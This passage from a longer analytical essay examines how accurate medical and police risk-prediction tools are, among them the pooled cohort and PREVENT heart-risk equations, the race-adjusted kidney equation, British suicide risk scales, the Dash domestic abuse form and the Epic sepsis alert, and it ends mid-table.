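Below the 7.5% line, the forecasts matched events almost exactly. Above 10%, the equations predicted about a quarter too many events, but most of those people would also have qualified for a statin on the correct figure. The five-year count may also have been too low, because REGARDS relied mainly on reports from participants and their families to identify heart attacks and strokes. Among 3,333 participants with records from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, adding hospital claims removed the overestimate. In the top risk band, the equations predicted 16.4 events per 1,000 people per year, and 17.4 occurred.

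These results are the best argument for the equations. They show that Ridker and Cook's figures exaggerated the error for typical statin candidates, though REGARDS could check only five years of the ten-year forecast. In the wider group of 18,498 people, which included those with diabetes and those already on statins, the equations predicted 17.8 events in the top risk band, and 12.6 occurred.

Evidence from elsewhere was less favourable. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) combined 38 studies of the 2013 equations and two older Framingham models. All three overestimated risk on average, with 58 to 79 events for every 100 predicted, depending on the model and the patients' sex. The error was larger in Europe than in the United States and larger for people at high risk. For 82% of people, the predicted and observed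 risks fell on the same side of the 7.5% line. For 17%, only the predicted risk was above the line, and for 1%, only the observed risk was. So nearly all the errors that could change a decision favoured treatment. The calculation assumes that treatment during the follow-up years did not reduce the number of events, though it probably did to some extent.

Damen and colleagues found that re-estimating the baseline, *S* in the formula above, for the local population often removed much of the error. The weights could stay the same because age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol still predicted heart disease about as they had before, and only the general level of risk was wrong.

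### Why the equations stayed

Guideline writers did not adopt that repair. Damen and colleagues complained that researchers had discussed the need for updating for more than 15 years and that "still nothing has changed". Yet they too advised American doctors to keep using the 2013 equations for now, because researchers had not studied the alternatives in enough detail.

The American College of Cardiology's *Revised Pooled Cohort Equations for Estimating ASCVD Risk* (2018) summarises a study that built new equations from data on 26,689 adults in six American cohorts. It names old data as a possible cause of the overestimates, particularly data from the Framingham study, whose participants were 32 to 62 years old in 1948. The cholesterol guideline issued in 2018 kept the 2013 equations and the 7.5% threshold.

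The 7.5% threshold made the calculator hard to replace, because it was meaningful only for that calculator's risk estimates. If a committee had adopted a calculator with lower estimates and kept the threshold, it would have withdrawn its advice from 14 million to 17 million people, according to two later analyses. The committee could have changed the threshold too, but then it would have had to justify the new one. Ioannidis pointed out that no randomised trial had shown which threshold was best, or shown that the 2013 equations were better than earlier ones at identifying the patients who benefit most.

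The harm from keeping the equations was also hard to see. Statins are cheap, and Damen and colleagues regarded them as effective, with limited side effects. If a patient takes one needlessly and never has a heart attack, the drug appears to him and his doctor to have worked. The two associations could also leave doctors and patients to deal with the error, since the guideline told doctors to begin a discussion at 7.5%, not to prescribe automatically. In a special report on risk assessment issued alongside the 2018 guideline, the associations gave their own reason for keeping the 2013 equations, which was that researchers had widely validated them and they remained broadly useful. We can only infer how much the other considerations mattered.

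### PREVENT and the 2026 guideline

The American Heart Association published the replacement, the PREVENT equations, in November 2023. Its researchers built and tested them on the records of more than six million American adults. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that PREVENT drops race and adds kidney function, body mass index and current statin use. The equations cover people from age 30 rather than 40, and they also estimate 30-year risk for those under 60.

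*External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested PREVENT on a nationally representative sample. PREVENT ranked people by risk better than the 2013 equations did and was better calibrated. The study measured deaths over ten years, so it is weaker evidence about the non-fatal heart attacks and strokes that make up much of what the equations forecast.

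In August 2025, the American blood pressure guideline adopted PREVENT to decide which people with mildly raised blood pressure should take drugs. The cholesterol guideline followed in March 2026, and it "retires and replaces" the 2018 version (American Heart Association, *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, 2026).

This time the committee changed the thresholds along with the equations. Khan and Eaton set out the new rules in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Doctors should recommend a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and may reasonably offer one from 3% after a discussion. They may also offer one to people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3%, if their LDL cholesterol is high (160 to 189 mg/dL) or their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

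Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) gives the committee's reasons. PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old calculator's, the benefits of statins in trials outweighed the harms from a ten-year risk of about 3%, and the 3% line covers about as many people as the old 5% line did. A patient who scored 7.5% on the old calculator would score roughly 4% on PREVENT. If PREVENT is right, doctors had in effect been recommending statins at about 4% since 2013, and the new 5% line is slightly stricter.

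The number of people affected depends on which recommendations are counted. Diao and colleagues applied both guidelines to national survey data on 24,199 adults. Counting only firm recommendations, 3.0 million fewer people were taking a statin or had a recommendation to take one. The new equations alone would have removed 10.4 million, but the lower threshold brought back 7.4 million. When the team also counted people to whom doctors may reasonably offer a statin, the total rose by 20.8 million, from 48% to 59% of adults aged 30 to 79. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a different team's figure of nearly 25 million more, which excludes people who already had heart disease or took cholesterol drugs.

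Most of the increase comes from the 30-year forecast. An editorial published with the second study defends it as a way to start conversations about prevention earlier, and there is evidence that long exposure to high cholesterol does harm. But nobody can check a 30-year forecast made in 2026 against the patient's outcome until 2056, and a wait of only ten years allowed the old error to persist. Many eligible adults are also not treated. Only 22% of the adults in Diao and colleagues' sample took a statin, less than half the share eligible under the 2018 guideline.

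Black adults lost the most from the switch to the new equations. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because the old equations assigned them a higher baseline risk, which ended when race was removed. The share of Black adults with a firm recommendation fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults. Under the broader count, the share rose by 6 points for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white Americans and are less likely to get a statin when guidelines call for one, so removing race could widen a gap in care even though it makes the formula look fairer.

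### The race term in kidney function estimates

Kidney specialists had removed race from their own formula two years before PREVENT appeared, with the opposite effect on Black patients. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The standard 2009 equation then multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9. American patients who are not on dialysis start to earn waiting time for a transplant only when their estimate falls to 20, so the multiplier could prevent a Black patient from earning waiting time even though a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test would earn it.

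A similar multiplier had been in use since 1999, so the term lasted more than two decades. But the change was quick once the profession formally took up the issue. The National Kidney Foundation, a patients' charity, and the American Society of Nephrology, the specialists' association, set up a joint task force in 2020. In September 2021 it recommended that every American laboratory switch immediately to an equation that researchers had re-estimated without race.

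Changing equations was harder for cardiologists than for kidney specialists. A laboratory calculates kidney function and prints it on the test report, so one change to its software reaches every doctor who orders the test. The kidney societies could also leave the treatment thresholds unchanged. Diao and colleagues used the new kidney equation to calculate the kidney function input for the PREVENT heart risk equations.

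The transplant system also corrected the waiting times of patients whom the old formula had delayed. In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American waiting list, banned race-based estimates. From January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black patients on their lists who would have qualified sooner without the multiplier and to credit them with the lost time. By spring 2024 more than 14,000 patients had received credit, averaging about two years each.

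## Suicide risk scales and the domestic abuse checklist in Britain

American laboratories could drop the old kidney equation by changing their software. Other predictive tools are harder to withdraw because they are forms that thousands of nurses, doctors and police officers fill in while talking to somebody in distress. British hospitals have long used such forms to score patients' risk of suicide, and British police forces use one to grade domestic abuse victims' risk of serious harm. Health authorities have told staff to replace the suicide scales with a method that makes no prediction. The minister responsible for the domestic abuse form said in 2025 that it did not work, but she kept it because she had no replacement.

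### Scales for predicting suicide

On a typical scale, staff tick the risk factors that apply to a patient and count the ticks. The SAD PERSONS scale takes its name from the initials of ten such factors, beginning with sex, age and depression. Staff use the total to classify the patient as low, medium or high risk, which may then determine whether the patient is treated or sent home.

*Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition* (Taylor, Steeg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 32 English hospitals used more than 20 tools between them. Some of the scales in use were designed for other purposes. SAD PERSONS was a training aid, and the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale measures impulsiveness, not the risk of self-harm. *How is suicide risk assessed in healthcare settings in the UK?* (Fedorowicz, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of English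 hospitals in which the most common tools were unvalidated forms that staff had written locally. It also summarises a 2020 study by Graney and colleagues, which found that most participating mental health organisations used the scores to decide how to manage patients. Staff in that study said the tools helped them to communicate but took up time, and that they had too little training.

A large test of one such form comes from the South London and Maudsley trust, which provides public mental health care to an area of 1.23 million people. Its staff write a brief note on the risks each patient poses or faces. If they judge any risk to be high, they must complete a longer form, which includes 15 suicide risk factors. *Can risk assessment predict suicide in secondary mental healthcare?* (Lopez-Morinigo, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) added up the ticks for 13,758 patients and linked the totals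 to death records. Between 2007 and 2015, 81 of these patients died by suicide.

The AUC was 0.67, so the scale ranked patients better than chance. At the best cut-off, five or more ticks, it flagged about 5,200 patients, of whom 53 died by suicide, a PPV of 1%. The other 28 suicides were among patients below the cut-off.

The brief notes did little better at picking out patients for the longer form. The suicide rate was 100 per 100,000 a year among patients with a completed form and 88 among those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra care for the first group may have prevented some deaths and narrowed the gap.

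Any forecast of suicide looks bad because suicide is rare, but repeated self-harm is not. Taylor and colleagues studied 483 visits to five English hospitals after self-harm, and 30% of them led to another within six months. SAD PERSONS had an AUC of only 0.55 for predicting which visits would be followed by another. One of its items, previous psychiatric care, scored 0.65 alone. The team then combined the best items from several scales into a new one, which scored 0.56.

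They had also asked clinicians and patients to estimate the chance of repetition on a scale from 1 to 10. The clinicians' estimates had an AUC of 0.74 and the patients' 0.71. This is the reverse of the usual result in the reviews that followed Meehl's book, and it shows that a poor fixed rule has no advantage. The study left out patients too ill to take part, and it was too small to test forecasts of suicide. Sarah Steeg and colleagues' study of about 4,000 emergency patients was large enough, and the four scales it tested were less accurate for suicide than for repeated self-harm.

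### Official advice against the scales

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommended structured risk assessment in 2004. In 2011 it advised staff not to use scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. In 2022 it repeated this advice and extended it to ratings of low, medium or high risk, however staff arrive at them.

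In April 2025, 14 years after NICE first gave this advice, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published *Staying safe from suicide*. It acknowledged that sorting patients into fixed risk categories was "still widespread" and called the practice "unacceptable". It attributed it to what it called myths, including the belief that the labels protect staff from liability.

In the method that replaces suicide risk scales, the clinician and patient work out together what makes it hard for the patient to stay safe, what raises the danger and what lowers it. They don't have to calculate a score or predict whether the patient will attempt suicide. NHS England's example is an invented patient, Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. Drinking makes him more likely to act on the impulse, and his close relationship with his brother protects him. He and the clinician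 then write a safety plan that covers his warning signs, ways of coping, people to call and how to keep dangerous things out of reach.

Some psychiatrists doubt that NHS England's position will end risk prediction. In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) welcomed the position but objected that clinicians must still write a "risk formulation" at every assessment. They fear that the phrase will encourage staff to keep predicting by other means.

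It is unclear how many services have stopped using the labels since April 2025. *The experiences of 'Suicide Prevention Champions' in the UK National Health Service* (McDonogh, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes personal formulations as replacing a past reliance on risk ratings. But this description is background to 2023 interviews with ten people about staff training, so it is better evidence of policy than of what happens on wards.

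### The low-risk paradox

According to NHS England, 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. This is the most quoted argument against the scales. It does not prove that prediction doesn't work, although NHS England calls it the "low-risk paradox" and treats it as proof.

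Suppose a service has 10,000 patients and staff label 500 of them high risk and the other 9,500 low risk. If 1% of the high-risk patients and 0.2% of the low-risk patients die by suicide, there are 5 deaths in the high-risk group and 19 in the low-risk group. Each high-risk patient is five times as likely to die by suicide, but 79% of the deaths (19 of 24) are in the low-risk group because it contains 95% of the patients.

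If staff had assigned the 500 high-risk labels at random, about 95% of the deaths would have been in the low-risk group. The actual share was 79%, so the labels did somewhat better than chance. But if staff had rated 80% of their patients low risk, chance alone would have put about 80% of the deaths in that group. The national figure covers only the deaths, so it is hard to interpret without the share of all patients whom staff rated low risk.

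The South London data show the same pattern. About 4% of patients there had ten or more ticks, and they accounted for 8 of the 81 suicides. Their suicide rate was about two and a half times that of the other patients, but 90% of the suicides were among patients with fewer than ten ticks.

The PPV is a stronger argument against the scales. In the invented service, 495 of the 500 high-risk patients do not die by suicide, and no realistic improvement in the scale would change this much. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues cite a calculation for a group with a very high suicide rate, 250 per 100,000 people a year. Even a test that correctly identified 99% of the people who would die by suicide and 99% of those who would not would have a PPV of only 20%. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) cites a more realistic estimate for psychiatric inpatients.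 On assumptions that favour prediction, about 3% of the patients in the top category would die by suicide in the year after discharge, and about 60% of all the suicides would be in the lower category.

Many people who attempt suicide decide to do so only minutes beforehand, so at the time of the assessment there may be no decision to discover. The way staff phrase their questions can also affect patients' answers. In a study that Fedorowicz and colleagues describe, patients were more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when the question was phrased negatively, and more than half of the psychiatrists asked in a way that invited a no.

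The other serious objection is that staff use the label to withhold care. Suppose a follow-up programme prevents a quarter of suicides. If the invented service offered it only to the high-risk group, it would prevent 1.25 deaths on average. Offering it to the low-risk group as well would prevent another 4.75. A service with only 500 places should still give them to the high-risk group, where the programme would prevent one death for every 400 people treated, compared with one for every 2,000 in the low-risk group. The label can therefore be a defensible way to allocate scarce places, but it is a bad reason to refuse treatment to a patient who is ill and asking for help, because the need to treat depression does not depend on the chance of suicide. One parent told NHS England that an assessor had asked their son "three crude questions from a checklist" and rated him low risk the day before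 he took his own life.

### The case for better models

Some researchers want to improve prediction rather than abandon it. The psychiatrist Seena Fazel and his colleagues at Oxford have used Swedish national records to build formulas that estimate a patient's probability of suicide within a year. They argue that clinicians will go on judging risk regardless of the guidelines, and that a tested formula makes their judgement more consistent and easier to check. Taylor and colleagues are sceptical of scales but accept that machine learning on larger samples might predict better than the scales they tested.

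A low probability can justify treatment if unnecessary treatment does little harm, as with statins, which American doctors now recommend at a ten-year risk of 5%. But a high suicide rating can lead to a hospital admission, and NHS England warns that fear of admission often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings.

A trial could settle whether patients do better when their clinicians have such a formula, but detecting a fall from 5 deaths to 4 per 1,000 patients would take roughly 70,000 patients in each group. Until someone runs one, the choice between a good model and no model rests on indirect evidence. The case against the old scales is much stronger, because clinicians and patients can do better by guessing.

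### The Dash form

Since 2009, most British police forces have graded the danger to victims of domestic abuse as standard, medium or high using a form called Dash (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence). The charity now called SafeLives developed it with an adviser to the police chiefs' association. An officer who attends a call asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether the abuse is getting worse, and can record "yes", "no" or "don't know" for most of them. Fourteen or more yes answers point to a high grade, but the officer makes the final decision (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022, *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*).

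A high grade means that the officer thinks serious harm could happen at any time. It leads to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, where the police and other services agree on a plan to protect the victim and deal with the abuser. Demony and Tabahriti (2025) report in *UK minister says domestic abuse risk assessment tool 'doesn't work'* that victims usually need this grade to get such help. Officers are therefore rationing help when they fill in the form, whether or not they see it that way.

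Police forces adopted the Dash checklist without a proper evaluation, and the first warning was how differently they used it. Of the 28 forces for which the police inspectorate had figures in 2014, ten graded fewer than 10% of their domestic abuse cases as high risk and three graded more than 80%. This variation is far too large to reflect real differences in danger.

### What police records show

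Later studies compared officers' grades with what happened to the victims. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) examined about 61,000 incidents in a large, unnamed force and found the grades little better than random. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used calls to Greater Manchester Police. Within a year, 15.6% of the calls graded high risk were followed by a further report of violence with injury or a sexual offence, compared with 11.5% of the rest. The AUC was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

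News reports usually give the results as the share of victims whom officers missed. In Greater Manchester, 89% of the calls that were followed by further violence had been graded medium or standard. In the 2022 study by Turner and colleagues, the figure was 96% for victims of abuse by a partner. These figures need the same check as the 80% figure for suicide, and here the share of cases graded high is known.

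| Forecast | Cases it placed in the high category | Share of later serious harm found among them |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, Greater Manchester | 8.5% | 11.2% |
| Officers, unnamed force, partner abuse | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Statistical model, unnamed force, partner abuse | 4.2% | 19.1% |

Assigning the high grades at random would give the same percentage in both columns. The Manchester officers did slightly better than chance, and the officers in the unnamed force did slightly worse. The missed cases therefore count against Dash, because random grading would have missed about as many.

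The model in the last row used information that the police already held, mostly criminal records and earlier reports of abuse. The most useful predictor was how recently the abuser had last been reported, and adding the Dash answers made almost no difference to the model's performance. When the model graded as many cases high-risk as the officers did, it identified five times as many of the victims who later suffered serious harm, though it still missed 81% of them. About one in six of its high-risk grades proved correct, compared with about one in thirty of the officers'.

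If the conferences protected some high-risk victims, the officers' grades would look worse than they were, like the warnings in the hospital ward example. But this cannot explain the whole result. Even if the conferences had halved the number of high-risk victims who suffered serious harm, the officers in the unnamed force would have found only about 7% of the victims without them, compared with the model's 19%. The records also leave out unreported violence, and nobody knows how including it would change the comparison.

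### Whether to blame the form or the police

Ellen Miller, the chief executive of SafeLives, told Reuters that "the problem is not the DASH" and blamed the values and behaviour of police officers (*Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool*, 2025). The case of Bethany Fields gives this some support. She reported at a police station that her former boyfriend had threatened to kill her, but the police did not assess her as high risk. He stabbed her to death a month later. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates complaints against the police, found that the officer was too inexperienced for the task and lacked supervision.

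But it also criticised the form. When officers can tick "don't know", they are less likely to find out whether the answer is yes, so the victim is less likely to reach the number of ticks needed for a high-risk grade. In the data for the 2019 study, 19% of the forms had "not known" against every question.

Grogger and colleagues replaced the officers' judgement with an algorithm that graded calls from the answers to the checklist. When it gave a high grade to about as many calls as the officers had, violence followed about 11% of the remaining calls, compared with 11.5% under the officers' grades. Better judgement would therefore have helped very little, because the answers contained little information. The way officers ask the questions may be the reason. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the problem is the encounter itself, in which an officer questions a victim soon after an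 attack, often in a hurry. If so, better questions on the same form would not solve it.

### A minister's admission and a review by the tool's owner

In August 2025 Jess Phillips, the minister responsible for protecting victims of domestic abuse, told the BBC that her instinct was that Dash did not work, but that "until I can replace it with something that does" the authorities had to make the best of it (*Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says*). She also said that no form could be perfect, because the danger to a victim could change within twenty minutes, and that the help that followed mattered much more than the score. Relatives of women who had been killed after receiving a lower grade were by then considering legal action.

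The government had already asked SafeLives to do an initial study of how agencies identify and manage risk. Critics objected that the owner of the tool should not examine the system built around it. Tsantekidou (2025), in *Did Labour let down abused women?*, compared the arrangement to letting water company bosses report on how well the government regulates water. SafeLives also sells training in using Dash, though Miller said this was not a major source of income.

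The scope of the work was confused from the start. Miller first told Reuters that it would examine how a review of Dash might work and how "a bigger rewrite could happen". Two weeks later, SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) described the project as a short exercise to gather views, not a review or rewrite of the form. The Home Office, the ministry in charge, also said that the project was not a formal review of Dash. The charity itself called for a government review and said that it had done so for years. No one had the task of changing Dash, although everybody involved accepted that it needed to change.

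### DARA, the police alternative

The police had begun to look for an alternative ten years earlier. According to *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), a statement by the National Police Chiefs' Council, the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, reviewed Dash in 2015. It found that officers applied the form inconsistently and gave too little attention to controlling behaviour. The College searched the international literature and found nothing better, so it developed its own form, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), which has more open questions.

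In 2022 the police chiefs decided that forces should use DARA. Three years later, 20 of the 39 forces that answered the BBC's freedom of information requests were still using Dash. Devon and Cornwall did not change until 30 June 2025.

The evidence for DARA is also weaker than it sounds. The College of Policing's *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* reports that the proportion of officers whose grade matched that of a domestic abuse expert rose by 38% in a pilot. This measures agreement with an expert, not whether the victims graded high were the ones abusers later harmed, which is the test that Dash failed.

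DARA is a form for police officers only. Social workers, health workers and charities also use Dash, and the College and SafeLives both recommend that specialist services continue to use it. Many charities' contracts with public bodies require it. Devon & Cornwall Police stated that its contractors and partners still used Dash after its officers had changed to DARA. In June 2026 SafeLives was still listing a Dash course for staff in health, housing and education, which suggests that the form remained in use outside the police.

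### Removing the forecast or waiting for a better one

Phillips argues for keeping Dash on the assumption that victims would be worse off without it. The police data give little reason to think they would be worse off without its risk grades, which predict hardly better than chance. SafeLives makes a better case, based on the form's other functions. The form gives agencies a common language and helps a victim talk about the danger she is in, and the charity argues that withdrawing it without a tested alternative could be unsafe.

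Those functions do not depend on the grade. An agency could keep the conversation and drop the risk category, which is close to what NHS England did when it replaced the suicide labels with formulation and safety planning. This is harder for domestic abuse because the grade also determines whose case goes to a conference, and if officers stopped grading, somebody would need another way to choose.

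One candidate is the statistical model, which did better than the officers in the 2022 study and uses records that the police already have. The College of Policing holds that existing models cannot yet replace the interview with the victim, but officers could continue these interviews while using the model to choose cases for urgent attention. The model would still miss most of the victims who are later harmed, and it could not account for abuse that had never come to the attention of the police.

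The health service has not worked out how to choose which patients to treat first either. NICE told staff not to use risk scales or risk labels to decide whom to treat, and to consider each person's needs instead. A clinic with more patients than appointments still has to see some patients before others, which may be one reason the labels stayed in use for so many years after the advice against them.

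Refuge (2025), another domestic abuse charity, says that no case is low-risk and that every victim should have access to support. Supporting every victim would remove the need for a grade, but would also require much more help, since the police record more than 400,000 incidents of domestic abuse a year.

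## The Epic sepsis alert in American hospitals

In many American hospitals, software automatically calculates a sepsis risk score for every patient every 15 minutes, whereas British nurses and police officers fill in their risk forms by hand. Epic Systems, a company in Wisconsin, supplies the score with its electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version before independent researchers had published a test of it. A team at the University of Michigan published a test in 2021 and found that the score ranked patients poorly by their risk of sepsis. Four years later, more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version.

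### How a score becomes an alert

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) puts adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States at 1.7 million a year, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors treat sepsis mainly with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. They can easily miss it early on, because fever and a fast heart rate have many causes and no single test confirms the diagnosis. An alert that identified sepsis a few hours before doctors did would therefore be valuable.

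Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a weighted sum, like the heart disease equations. Its inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. Epic set the weights using records from three health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who then headed the Michigan hospital's committee on clinical algorithms, said in University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours.

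Each hospital sets a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan used 6. Such a low threshold makes false alarms inevitable. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in the next six hours. A patient who stays for three days gets 288 scores, and a single score of 6 sets off the alert.

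### Hundreds of hospitals before an independent test

Epic released the model in 2018, although University of Colorado Health had licensed it a year earlier. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on 8,206 stays at five of the Colorado system's hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used. One author worked for Epic, so the test was not independent.

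But the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues noted that the model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

Epic told its customers that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, in documents that outsiders could not read. The Michigan researchers blamed the model's spread on loose federal regulation and on how easily a hospital can switch on software that comes with its record system. Epic also gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms, according to a 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

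### The Michigan validation

The Michigan team's test, published in June 2021, covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. The alert's AUC was 0.63.

At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. These included 843 sepsis cases, so its PPV was 12%. The model found 33% of all sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). Flagging 18% of stays at random would have found about 18% of the cases. In all but 183 of the cases the model found, doctors had already given antibiotics in good time. Staff would therefore have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have brought forward.

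Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration", according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and Michigan used it for its own alerts. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63.

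### Why the model repeated what doctors already suspected

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between the two results to different definitions of sepsis, rather than to a miscalculation by Epic. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill inconsistently, and when doctors miss a case of sepsis, as they sometimes do, it is unlikely to get a billing code. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis.

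The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's next score, and at 12:15 the doctor gets an alert to consider sepsis. If the patient's organs begin to fail at 1:00, a test that checks only whether the alert came before the onset will count it as a correct forecast, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

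Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such alerts. They analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and recalculated its accuracy after discarding the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | PPV | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
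| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those that also came before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model did no better than chance on the scores that could have told doctors something new. Of the patients it flagged, 5% developed sepsis, the same rate as among all patients. Some loss of accuracy is expected early in a stay, when a patient's record holds less information, but an early warning has to work with that information.

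Michigan's results were not unusual. A 2026 meta-analysis put the model's average AUC at 0.65, below the range Epic had reported (TechTarget, *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). Epic answered that most of the studies had tested its older models. Another study, of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, found that version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

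### The Covid-19 shutdown

Michigan had switched the alerts off once before, in April 2020, after nurses complained of too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first Covid-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found a similar surge elsewhere. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients had fallen from 10,159 to 6,634. That fall alone would have raised the share to about 14% if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

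This is a case of drift, because many patients now had fevers from something other than the bacterial infections that caused most sepsis in the model's development data. The researchers did not check how many of the extra alerts were false. Correct alerts could also have been disruptive, since hospitals had planned their response around bacterial sepsis.

The shutdown was temporary. When the university announced the 24-hospital study in November 2021, Singh said, in the present tense, that Michigan uses a threshold of 6. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan and three other health systems ran live alerts on version 1 until they switched to version 2. Michigan switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their test, whereas the nurses' complaints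 had stopped the alerts within weeks. Extra alerts interrupt staff immediately, while a case that the model misses looks the same as it would in a hospital without the model.

### Version 2

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of onset, and that Epic was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

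The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ function to worsen by a set amount around the time that doctors suspect an infection. Ordering a culture and giving antibiotics counts as suspecting one, so a patient whom nobody treated for infection still cannot count as a missed case.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters, including emergency visits, at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. About 3% of the patients developed sepsis. All four systems had first trained version 2 on local records. Version 1 kept running in the background with its scores hidden from staff, so the team could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, and version 1 between 0.65 and 0.84. When the team counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics,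 a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so its accuracy no longer came mainly from doctors' existing suspicions.

Version 1 did worse than version 2 at every site, even though its scores were hidden and nobody could act on them. This is evidence against the suggestion by van Amsterdam and colleagues that the sepsis alert may have tested badly because staff acted on its warnings. Live alerts may instead have made version 2 look better than it was, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that help to define a case. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

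To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, so the same score did not mean the same thing at every hospital. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the 60% excludes patients who met the sepsis definition before a reliable score was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model would have warned staff about roughly 42% of the total.

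Epic reports an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, which is consistent with these results, but outsiders still have little access to the evidence. Wong and colleagues got Epic's figures in a Microsoft Teams meeting with its staff.

### Counting patients and counting scores

Wong and colleagues calculated the PPV per patient and per prediction. The per-patient PPV is the share of patients with any score above the threshold who went on to develop sepsis during their stay. The per-prediction PPV is the share of scores above the threshold that were followed by sepsis within a set time, such as four hours.

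| Site | AUC by patient | PPV by patient | PPV by prediction, four hours | High scores for each correct one |
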